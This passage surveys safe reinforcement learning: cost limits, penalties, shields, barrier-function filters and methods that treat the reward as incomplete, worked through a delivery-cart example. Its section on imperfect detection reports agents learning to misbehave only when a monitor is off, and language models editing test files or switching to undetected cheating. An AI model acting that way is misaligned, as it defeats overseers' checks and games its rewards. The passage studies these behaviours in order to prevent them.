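Even the best result doesn't establish the chance limit the team wanted. Its violation rate of 0.15% means about three violations per 2,250-step run, but the condition provides a guarantee only if the average number of violations per run is well below one.

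During training, the agent at first followed the demand and broke both limits, because the multipliers had not yet grown. This did no harm, since all 21,600 training runs took place in a simplified model of the plant. Sun and colleagues then tested a policy trained this way on a more detailed simulator. The policy followed the demand until one temperature approached its limit, and then its commands began to oscillate and made other parts of the plant unstable. They think the simplified model failed to capture how the reactor responds to sudden commands because the model had been trained only on smooth changes.

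**Learning from rare accidents.** On a real machine, the early violations would be real accidents. Suppose the delivery cart's multiplier starts at 100, which is enough to deter deliberate crashes, and rises by 90 at each update while the cart drives fast. The cart slows down only once the multiplier passes 2,020, which takes 22 updates. If each update uses 1,000 runs to measure the collision rate, the cart will have hit about 220 people by then.

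Smaller batches would reduce the number of injuries, but they contain too few runs to measure how often a rare event occurs. A cart that collides in 0.1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. The designers would need about 3,000 collision-free runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. At 100 deliveries a day, those runs would take a month, during which the policy could not change.

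*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related obstacle for methods that estimate which states are safe. As the policy improves, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimate gets worse, which can then make the policy less safe. In 10,000 runs, the fast cart would provide about 100 collision examples and the slow cart only one.

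### Penalties under imperfect detection

The calculations so far assume that the agent pays for every violation. In practice, a sensor or a program has to detect the violation first. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule is the better policy whenever:

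gain from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the cart's designers penalize speeding, and a camera checks a random 10% of runs. Driving fast gains 20 points. A penalty of 100 points lowers the agent's reward by only 10 points on average, so speeding still earns more than driving slowly. The penalty has to exceed 200 points before driving slowly is better.

This assumes that the cart can't detect whether the camera is on. If its sensors pick up the camera's indicator light, the agent can learn to drive slowly when the light is on and fast when it is off. The camera is then off during every fast run, so no penalty is large enough to prevent speeding. Leike and colleagues' agents learned the same kind of policy in the absent supervisor environment.

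Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe because the agent has more chances to learn how to avoid the monitor. A better monitor helps, but the agent may still find the remaining gaps. Separate safety training has a similar weakness if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary work. A cart trained for safety only with test dummies might learn to slow down for dummies but not for people.

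When the monitor misses violations at random, designers can either improve detection or raise the penalty. A 50% chance of detection with a penalty of 40 offsets the cart's gain of 20 points on average, as does a 1% chance with a penalty of 2,000. The second option is cheaper to install, but its signal is much noisier, so the agent would need about 100 times as many runs to estimate the average penalty equally well.

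False alarms are another reason to prefer better detection to harsher penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies this choice for firms that audit people who may be gaming a classification system. A firm that considers only its own costs chooses the harshest penalty allowed and the fewest checks. But if the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty, there is a best penalty for society, and it doesn't depend on how much people gain by gaming. When that gain rises, the right response is to check more often at the same penalty. If the cart's sensor sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person, a harsh penalty could discourage safe driving.

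The strained coils on TCV are the extreme case of poor detection, because the simulator did not calculate the strain and so a penalty on it would have had no effect.

Experiments with language models show that the effect of a penalty depends heavily on the detector. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a test program that the models could edit. After training on examples that included some cheating, one model learned to cheat in 96% of its final answers. Penalties reduced this to below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at the real puzzles. On a separate set of programming problems, cheating fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The detector caught all cheating in the puzzles, because cheating always required changing a file. But even with the largest penalty, a cheating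 answer earned 0.25 points and an honest failure earned 0, so the model still had an incentive to cheat on puzzles it could not solve.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzles with a detector that recognized only one of three ways to cheat. The penalty eliminated that method, but the model learned to cheat in another way, undetected, in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. As an alternative, the team left the reward unchanged and used the detector to confine what the model learned from flagged answers to a set of added parameters. Removing these parameters after training brought all three kinds of cheating close to zero. *hacktrace* (2026) found that a penalty can also work well if the detector is hard to evade. Its detector cut cheating among passing answers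 from 95.9% to 4.0% in one model, while models learned to evade a simpler detector based on word frequencies.

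## Shields that block unsafe actions

Penalties and cost limits influence what an agent learns, but they don't stop it from taking a dangerous action during or after training. A shield is a separate module between the policy and the machine. It checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that are unsafe.

The simplest shield is a permanent restriction, such as removing the misused coils from the TCV controller's action space. Most shields block actions depending on the state, because full speed may be safe in an empty hall but unsafe beside a row of doors. Such a shield needs a model of what the machine and its surroundings can do, and a precise definition of "unsafe".

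### Blocking discrete actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training. An engineer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, which lists what could happen next but not how likely each outcome is.

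A program then treats the problem as a game. At each turn, the environment may do anything the model permits, and the agent responds with an action. The program finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the agent in one of these states.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

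This worst-case method would be too strict for the delivery cart. If the model permits someone to step out directly in front of it, however rarely, the only safe action is to stand still. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a toolkit that can use probabilities instead. It works in five steps:

1. The engineer describes the machine and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, keeping only the features that matter for safety.
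2. The engineer states a safety property, such as never entering a lava tile.
3. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state, meaning the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.
4. The engineer sets a threshold, and the shield blocks every action whose risk is above it.
5. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

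The formula for the risk is:

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × (lowest possible chance of a violation from s′)

Suppose that when the cart passes a doorway at full speed, there is a 2% chance that someone steps out close in front of it, and that even hard braking then fails half the time. If there is no other danger, the risk of passing at full speed is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. A shield with a risk threshold of 0.5% would block this action, so the cart would have to slow down first.

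Pranger and Könighofer tested the toolkit in a grid world where an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. On each slippery tile, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt. They trained some agents with shields, using thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and others without. The shields forced the agent to keep a minimum distance from the lava. With a stricter threshold, the agent must stay farther away. In a simplified calculation where each slip moves the agent one tile closer, an agent two tiles away has about a 1% chance of slipping twice in a row and falling in. From three tiles away, the chance is about 0.1%.

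The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of a whole run, so the shielded agents' few falls are consistent with a working shield. An agent that takes 50 actions in a run, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 39% chance of disaster overall. A designer who wants to limit the risk per run needs to set the per-action threshold much lower than that limit.

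In another grid world, the agent had to avoid being caught by a patrolling opponent. Pranger and Könighofer assumed the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent and set the threshold to zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively. But the toolkit has to list every state separately, so it works only for small problems.

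### Correcting continuous commands

A motor voltage or a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a program can't list the commands one by one. Engineers instead use a safety filter, which calculates the nearest safe command. Many filters rely on a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive where the machine is safe and negative where it isn't. The filter requires:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

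Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the limit, only slowly when it is close, and not at all when it is at the limit. A machine that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition therefore remains safe.

If the proposed command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula for the case where the command is a velocity v and α(h) is a constant α times h:

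v_safe = v + ∇h × (−αh − ∇h·v) / |∇h|²

The gradient ∇h points in the direction that increases h fastest. Suppose the cart is moving forward at 4 metres per second and drifting sideways at 1 metre per second towards a wall half a metre away. If h is the distance to the wall and α is 1 per second, the cart may approach the wall at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The filter therefore halves the sideways drift and leaves the forward speed unchanged.

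This formula assumes that the cart can change its velocity instantly. In reality it needs room to brake, and h has to take that into account. Suppose the cart brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and people never appear less than 4 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a cart at speed v stops within v²/5 metres, so while the corridor is clear the designers can use:

h = 4 − v²/5

The value of h reaches zero at 4.47 metres per second, the highest speed from which the cart can stop in time. With α set to 1 per second, the condition also limits acceleration to h/(0.4v). At 4 metres per second, h is 0.8, so the cart may accelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. If the policy requests 1, the filter sends 0.5 to the motor. The permitted acceleration shrinks to zero as the speed approaches 4.47.

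If someone steps out 4 metres ahead and stands still, the designers replace the 4 in the formula with the actual distance to the person. At top speed, h is then zero, so the cart must brake at the full 2.5 metres per second squared to satisfy the condition, and it stops just in time.

At 4.47 metres per second, the 100-metre trip takes 22.4 seconds, only 2.4 seconds longer than at the original fast speed. The reward still has no collision term. The agent drives as fast as the filter permits, and as long as the assumptions hold, it hits nobody. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds before braking would lower the maximum safe speed to 4 metres per second and lengthen the trip to 25 seconds.

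### What the proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield always enforces the stated requirements and always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. They also proved that it blocks as little as possible, rejecting an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. These proofs assume that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If something happens that the model rules out, that counts as a win for the machine in the game, and the guarantee no longer applies.

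A safety filter's condition describes continuous change, but a digital controller sends commands at intervals. Yang and colleagues proved that after k steps of length Δt:

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − error

The error shrinks to zero as the time steps get shorter, and they consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds short enough in practice. Their proof assumes a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A walking robot doesn't move like that, so the proof covers a simplified version of it.

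A valid h is also hard to find for a machine with many moving parts. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids writing one down by using a backup policy, whose only purpose is to bring the machine into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe forever. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy taking over, then restricts the command so that the machine can still safely reach that region within a fixed time.

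Engineers only have to prove that the small region and its simple controller are safe. The backup policy can be a neural network with no safety proof, because the filter checks the manoeuvre in simulation every time. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety in simulations of a vehicle keeping to its lane and a quadrotor flying loops. The quadrotor has 10 state variables, which is many for methods with this kind of guarantee. However, the proof assumes that the designers know the equations of motion, that the motion involves no randomness, and that the machine starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. A gust of wind or a worn brake would violate these assumptions.

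A statistical test can replace the assumption of an accurate model. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, freeze a policy and its filter, run them on fresh simulated episodes and count the unsafe ones. If at most 8 out of 300 are unsafe, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe episodes is no more than 5%. They certified 68 of 80 policies trained with their filter, and none of the certified policies exceeded 5% in a further 200 episodes.

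A 5% limit is far too high for the delivery cart, because its fast policy hits someone in 1% of runs and would almost certainly pass the test. The certificate also covers only the test conditions and becomes invalid if the policy changes.

### Shields in training and in operation

Designers can add a shield to a trained policy without knowing how the agent learned it. Kushwaha and Biron did this with 120 policies trained by other methods. They could certify 78 without the shield and 114 with it. But a shield added after training can't prevent accidents during training, which matters if the agent trains on a real machine. In one simulated quadrotor task, an agent trained with the shield committed 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for an agent trained with a penalty and 24.5 for one trained with a cost limit.

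Using a shield during training can make the agent depend on it. Yang and colleagues measured this dependence in a simple simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained the agent in four ways and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
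| Safety reward | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did very well until the researchers turned the filter off, and then it did worse than an agent trained without any safety measure. The filter had corrected dangerous commands during training, so the agent had little reason to learn to avoid them.

The safety reward addresses this problem by subtracting points when a proposed command breaks the barrier condition, with a larger penalty the further the proposal is from the corrected command. Without the filter, an agent trained with this reward succeeded in 92.7% of layouts.

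Most of that improvement came from the reward, since agents trained with the safety reward alone succeeded almost as often, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points is small enough to be chance. The filter made a clearer difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's motion in training and testing. Agents then succeeded 91.7% of the time with the filter and 87.6% without it. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would be its main advantage on a real machine.

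Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to run a robot without a filter, partly because noisy sensors make filters hard to use on hardware. In their own results, however, the best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter, compared with 1% with it, so a designer who can run the filter reliably should leave it on.

Sometimes a filter requires too much computation. Xu and Alrifaee (*Beyond Safety Filtering*, 2026) studied simulated vehicles at an intersection, where each vehicle's safe commands depend on what the others do. They used the barrier condition only to calculate a penalty, which does not block unsafe actions. The penalty worked better than rewards based on distance or time to collision, and it was less sensitive to the settings.

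### What to tell the learner about a replaced action

Suppose the cart's policy proposes 5 metres per second, the shield lowers it to 4.47, and the cart receives its usual reward. The training program has to credit that reward to the proposed speed or the actual speed.

A shield for discrete actions can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. Pranger and Könighofer call this a pre-shield. It works only with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A post-shield, which replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, works with any algorithm but may distort what the agent learns.

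**Crediting the proposed action** gives the agent the same reward for proposing 5 as for proposing 4.47, so it has no reason to stop proposing 5. This is harmless as long as the shield remains active. **Penalizing the replaced action** teaches the agent that proposing 5 is worse. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both options and say the shield must stay on after training in either case, because even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

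Crediting the proposal can also stop learning. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments on a pole-balancing task, 4 of 10 training runs never made progress. In one of these runs, the filter turned 55% of all possible commands into the same command. These all led to the same result, so the agent's estimates did not show which way to change its behaviour. The researchers then penalised the agent in proportion to the square of the correction. This pushed the agent towards commands that the filter would accept, and all four runs recovered. When the researchers made the penalty about three times as large, one run recovered only partly.

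**Crediting the executed action** gives the agent accurate information about 4.47 but none about 5, the speed it keeps proposing. When Kushwaha and Biron combined this with the penalty, 1 of 10 runs still stalled.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) credits the executed command but also uses the filter's formula to calculate how a change in the proposal would affect that command. For the cart, raising the proposal from 5 to 5.5 would leave the executed command unchanged. Cinun and Hu tested the importance of this calculation with a simulated four-legged robot on a map very different from those used in training. The robot reached its goal in 61.4% of runs when trained with the calculation, and in 6.2% when the training program instead assumed that any change in the proposal would pass through the filter unaltered.

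A penalty for corrections had mixed effects in the same study. Removing it raised success on that map from 61.4% to 76.2% but lowered success on an easier map from 98.8% to 95.6%. Designers can't assume that fewer corrections mean a better policy, since the penalty fixed stalled runs in one study but made the robot less successful on unfamiliar maps in another.

### Trials on walking robots

Yang and colleagues tested their method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained the policy in simulation with both the filter and the safety reward, then ran it on the robot without the filter. For walking among obstacles, h was the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. For climbing stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the front of the next step.

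The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs and indoor steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled under a policy trained without these additions. The trials show that the method can work on a complex machine, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or the success rate, so there is little evidence of its reliability. The filter was off during the trials, so they didn't test a shield in operation.

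Cinun and Hu kept their filter on in trials with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a laser scanner. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop. It checks 120 obstacle points at 20 future moments, a total of 2,400 conditions, and combines them into a single barrier function. They report 30 attempts per method at each of two obstacle layouts.

| Method | Success on layout 1 | Success on layout 2 |
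|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks whether the robot can stop | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Filter based on the current state only | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 0% |

On the first layout, the new filter succeeded in only three more runs out of 30 than the method of Yang and colleagues, which could easily be chance. The difference on the second layout is much too large to be chance. Cinun and Hu designed the winning method and ran the comparison themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

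Even with the best filter, about a quarter of the runs were unsuccessful. Cinun and Hu also prove safety, but only for a continuous model that represents the robot by its position and heading, and the proof checks the stopping manoeuvre only at the selected moments. The real robot has legs and sensor noise, and it receives a new command only ten times a second.

### Wrong models and changed conditions

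The cart's filter assumes braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If a wet floor reduces this to 1.5, the cart can't stop within 4 metres. It reaches the person with:

v² = 20 − 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 8

The cart therefore hits the person at 2.8 metres per second, faster than the slow policy ever drives. The filter has worked as designed and shows no sign of a problem until the cart fails to slow down as expected.

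Designers usually add a safety margin to allow for errors in the model. If they assume a braking deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared from the start, the maximum speed is 3.46 metres per second and the trip takes 28.9 seconds. But to choose the margin, they need to know how wrong the model could be, and they may not be able to learn that from their test data.

Kushwaha and Biron set margins large enough to cover 95% of their model's errors on data from an existing policy. The same margins covered as few as 3% of the errors in states that newly trained policies visited. The existing policy had nearly always given the same command in the same situation, so the data didn't show which effects came from the command and which from the situation. For one quadrotor, the model had the wrong sign for a motor's effect on vertical speed.

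Larger margins didn't solve this problem. They had to be 5 to 13 times as large to cover the errors, which left little motor power for corrections. Collecting data with much more random variation in the commands worked better, raising typical coverage on the quadrotors to between 88% and 96%. On a real machine, though, those random commands could be dangerous.

An accurate model can also become wrong when conditions change. Kushwaha and Biron made a simulated quadrotor 5% heavier after training. In both three-dimensional tasks, it fell below its minimum altitude in every episode despite the safety filter. Its thrust could vary by only 10% from the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the spare thrust available for climbing. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter broke the limit less often, in 65% and 73% of episodes.

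Replacing the learned model with the simulator's physical model made no difference. That model still used the original weight, so the result doesn't show whether a filter with the correct weight would have worked. A filter could estimate such changes during operation, but it also needs enough reserve power to respond to them. Kushwaha and Biron suggest a check before training that compares the largest correction the motors can make in one step with the safety margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning.

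Delays are another common change. When commands took effect one step late in the pole-balancing tasks, the filtered policies broke a limit in at least 93% of episodes, although unfiltered policies also failed in most of theirs. The cart's filter would also be vulnerable to delays because its formula ignores reaction time.

A model may also omit a danger. Kushwaha and Biron's filter protected the quadrotor's altitude but not its speed or most of its angles. In the two three-dimensional tasks, the filtered policies broke unprotected limits in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as policies trained without any safety measure. Policies trained with penalties or cost constraints that covered every limit broke none of them. Designers can combine the methods, using a filter for the limits they can model well and a cost constraint for the rest. Even then, an agent can hack its reward while staying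 within the limits that the shield enforces.

### Excess caution

A shield that guards against every possible error may make the machine useless. If people could appear 1 metre ahead of the cart instead of 4, its maximum speed would be 2.24 metres per second and the trip would take 44.7 seconds, longer than under the slow policy. If they could appear at any distance, the shield would have to keep the cart from moving at all.

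Kushwaha and Biron had this problem with simulated walking and running robots that had a speed limit. The robots lost most of their reward when the margins were large enough to pass the 5% test. Looking further ahead can have a similar effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would fail within a fixed number of steps. A longer horizon helped it predict falls that develop gradually, but the network became harder to train and could be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

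A backup policy that can recover from more states can reduce caution without weakening the safety requirement, because the filter can let the main policy visit those states. Yun and colleagues found that learned backup policies recovered from substantially more states than standard hand-designed policies did. A better sensor would similarly help the cart. If it could detect people 6 metres away and nobody ever appeared closer than that, the maximum speed would rise to 5.48 metres per second, above the original fast speed.

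### States with no safe action

A filter that checks only the current distance to a wall might let a cart get too close to stop. The shield must therefore block any action that would make a later crash unavoidable.

Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, builds a shield for a simulated aircraft flying at many times the speed of sound. The agent chooses the throttle and the angle of the wings to the airflow, and must stay within limits on heating and structural load. Before training, a program divides the possible states into a finite number of cells. It removes the actions that would break a limit at the next step, then repeatedly removes those that lead to a cell with no remaining safe action, until there are none left to remove. The aircraft can't stop in an emergency, so every permitted action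 has to leave it with a safe way to continue flying.

This works only if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the model is accurate. Otherwise the machine may end up with no safe action, so the designers must decide in advance what the shield should do then. Pranger and Könighofer's shield chooses among the least risky actions. Kushwaha and Biron's filter permits a breach of the barrier condition but penalizes it to keep it small. Once the machine crosses a limit, the filter is meant to keep the violation from getting worse, but it doesn't steer the machine back to safety. The cart would need a separate recovery rule, such as braking to a halt and waiting for someone to restart it.

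## Agents that treat the written reward as incomplete

Penalties, cost limits and shields restrict what an agent may do, but the agent still pursues the reward its designers wrote. Even with a perfect shield, a delivery cart rewarded for average speed could shuttle back and forth without making a delivery. Some researchers therefore build agents that treat the reward formula as evidence of what the designers want, and that act cautiously or ask for help in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

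### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an imaginary engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she leaves lava out of the reward. Adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour on any lawn or path she had in mind. Her reward is therefore good evidence of what she thinks about grass, but it gives no information about her view of lava.

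In inverse reward design, the agent starts with a set of candidates for the true reward and a prior probability for each. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term requires a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

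P(written reward | true reward) = exp(βV) / Z

V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Z is the sum of exp(βV) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the cart can take a carpeted route in 20 seconds or a tiled one in 24, and its designers wrote a reward that counts only time. The agent considers it equally likely that the carpet doesn't matter to them and that each trip over it lowers the true return by 10 points. The only other reward they might have written would have sent the cart over the tiles. The time-only reward and the alternative lead to true returns of −20 and −24 if the carpet doesn't matter, and −30 and −24 if it does. With β at 0.5, the designers would write the time-only reward 88% of the time if the carpet doesn't matter and 5% of the time if it does. The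 agent can therefore be 95% confident that driving on the carpet is acceptable.

If every corridor the designers had in mind was dry, no reward they could have written would lead to any driving through water there. The agent's probabilities for how the designers value driving on wet floors therefore do not change.

### Planning for the worst candidate

An agent with a set of candidate rewards isn't necessarily careful. If it maximizes the average return over the candidates, it behaves as if it had one formula, their average. Suppose the cart reaches a wet patch 2 metres long, and there is a 5% probability that the true reward subtracts 100 points for each metre of wet floor. The expected penalty for crossing is 10 points, which brings the expected total to −30. A dry detour takes 50 seconds and scores −50, so the cart drives through the water.

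Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst candidate instead. For each route ξ, the agent finds the lowest return under any candidate w, and it takes the route where this figure is highest:

max over ξ of [min over w of R_w(ξ)]

Crossing the wet patch now scores −220, and the cart takes the detour. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the average value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a grid where the agent doesn't know the reward of one tile. The average value was 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for avoiding it. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the value of crossing to 2.7, so the cautious agent avoided the tile.

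The main experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the simpler version, the agent could identify lava but had no reliable reward for it. In the harder version, it had no lava detector. Each cell produced 50 noisy measurements, and one form of the written reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain. In both versions, the cautious agent entered lava in fewer runs than an agent that took the written reward literally.

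Another test simulated reward hacking. Two sensors gave consistent readings of the terrain during training, but in the test, lava produced a target reading on one and a grass reading on the other. The cautious agent went to the real target, where both sensors gave a target reading. Both agents did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target before the reward was calculated.

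### When the true reward is not a candidate

An agent can be cautious only about differences between its candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method won't work well unless one of the candidates is close to the true reward. For example, if the agent saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours might be unable to represent what Alice wants.

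The strained coils on TCV illustrate another limit of inverse reward design. The policy presumably used the coils the same way in the simulator, and the designers accepted the results, which the method would count as evidence that such use was acceptable. The method helps with situations that are new to the agent, but not with harm that was present throughout training and that nobody could see. It also treats designers' errors as random, whereas the participants in Booth and colleagues' study often made the same error.

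More evidence can narrow the set of candidate reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the agent ask the designer to choose between reward functions. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues point out in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) that this assumes the designer already knows every component of the reward. In their method, a person watches the partly trained agent and marks the parts of a run that look wrong. This can reveal a forgotten objective, but only after the agent has done something bad.

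### Judging behaviour before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST that collects human judgements beforehand. A program first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imaginary runs, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, which the agent later uses as its reward. The program looks for four kinds of run:

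- runs on which the networks disagree most;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which expose reward hacking if the person labels them as bad;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which show whether the networks have recognized the real dangers;
- runs that differ most from those already labelled.

In a simple navigation test, the agent trained in a corner near the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose evaluators saw only real runs from the training corner never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows the ReQueST agent reaching the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of tests, so it sometimes stayed safe without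 finishing the task.

The researchers chose this layout so that real runs would rarely reach the trap. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. Learning to predict the environment also takes data, which Reddy and colleagues collected using random actions. On a real machine, such actions could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent. They suggest safe demonstrations as an alternative, but a model trained only on careful driving may predict a skid badly.

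*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used human feedback in a more realistic simulation and cut unsafe behaviour to about a tenth of what reinforcement learning typically requires. People still had to recognize unsafe or nearly unsafe states.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action when the evidence for it conflicts. Five value estimates and three annotators provide the evidence, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score:

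score = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here μ is the average estimated value, σ_m the disagreement among the value estimates, and σ_h the disagreement among the annotators. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5. An action with a μ of 10 and both disagreements at 1 scores 3.3, which is lower than the 4.3 for an action with a μ of 6 and both disagreements at 0.2.

When values are negative, the formula raises the scores of uncertain actions. An action worth −60 with a disagreement of 1 from each source scores −20, which is higher than the score of an action that is certain to be worth −40. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. The delivery cart loses a point every second, so the formula would favour uncertain actions.

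In a 10-by-10 grid, the goal was worth 10 points, three traps appeared to be worth 4 points a visit, and every other step subtracted 0.1 points. Over the last 100 training runs, a standard algorithm entered the traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's agent entered them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Constrained policy optimization, one of the cost-limit methods, did no better than the standard algorithm.

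But the agent may have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. On a smaller grid, where runs lasted up to 40 steps, its average true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by wandering for 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha says the agent converged on the goal, which would fit its observed return of 9.1. However, an agent that stays out of the trap should have the same observed and true return, so the two figures conflict.

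The annotators were programs, and Singha made one of them much less consistent at the traps than elsewhere. Real annotators might all make the same mistake, as they could with the robot claw that only appeared to grasp an object, and then they would not disagree. Without the annotators, disagreement among the value estimates still reduced trap visits on the small grid from 16.2 to 4 per run.

### Rejecting suspicious experience

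Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski work on what the agent learns from. Their method, presented in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), is for agents that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. Each stored item, called a transition, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Before storing a new one, the program does the following:

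1. It predicts the reward from past experience. If the actual reward is close to the prediction, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores them with the reward and value estimates that the agent had before the transition.
4. It discards the transition if the copy trained with it scores lower.

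The idea behind hackability can be applied to a single change of policy, which counts as reward hacking if it raises the written return and lowers the true one. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are always within ε of the true return, accepting a transition can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up.

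In one test, the agent had to move a box upwards. Pressing a button gave 5 points, but pressing it repeatedly meant moving the box down. The ordinary algorithm learned to press the button, while the new method rejected the transitions that led to it. When the researchers moved the bonus to a place where it didn't interfere with the task, the method accepted it. Discarding every surprising reward worked less well because it also threw away useful information.

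The team tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with 10 training runs each. In all seven tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm.

The agent needs to start with some experience free of reward hacking. In the grid worlds, the researchers provided this by initially removing the loophole. In the box task, 300 training steps on such data were enough, but without any, the method did no better than the ordinary algorithm. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never triggered the planted bonus.

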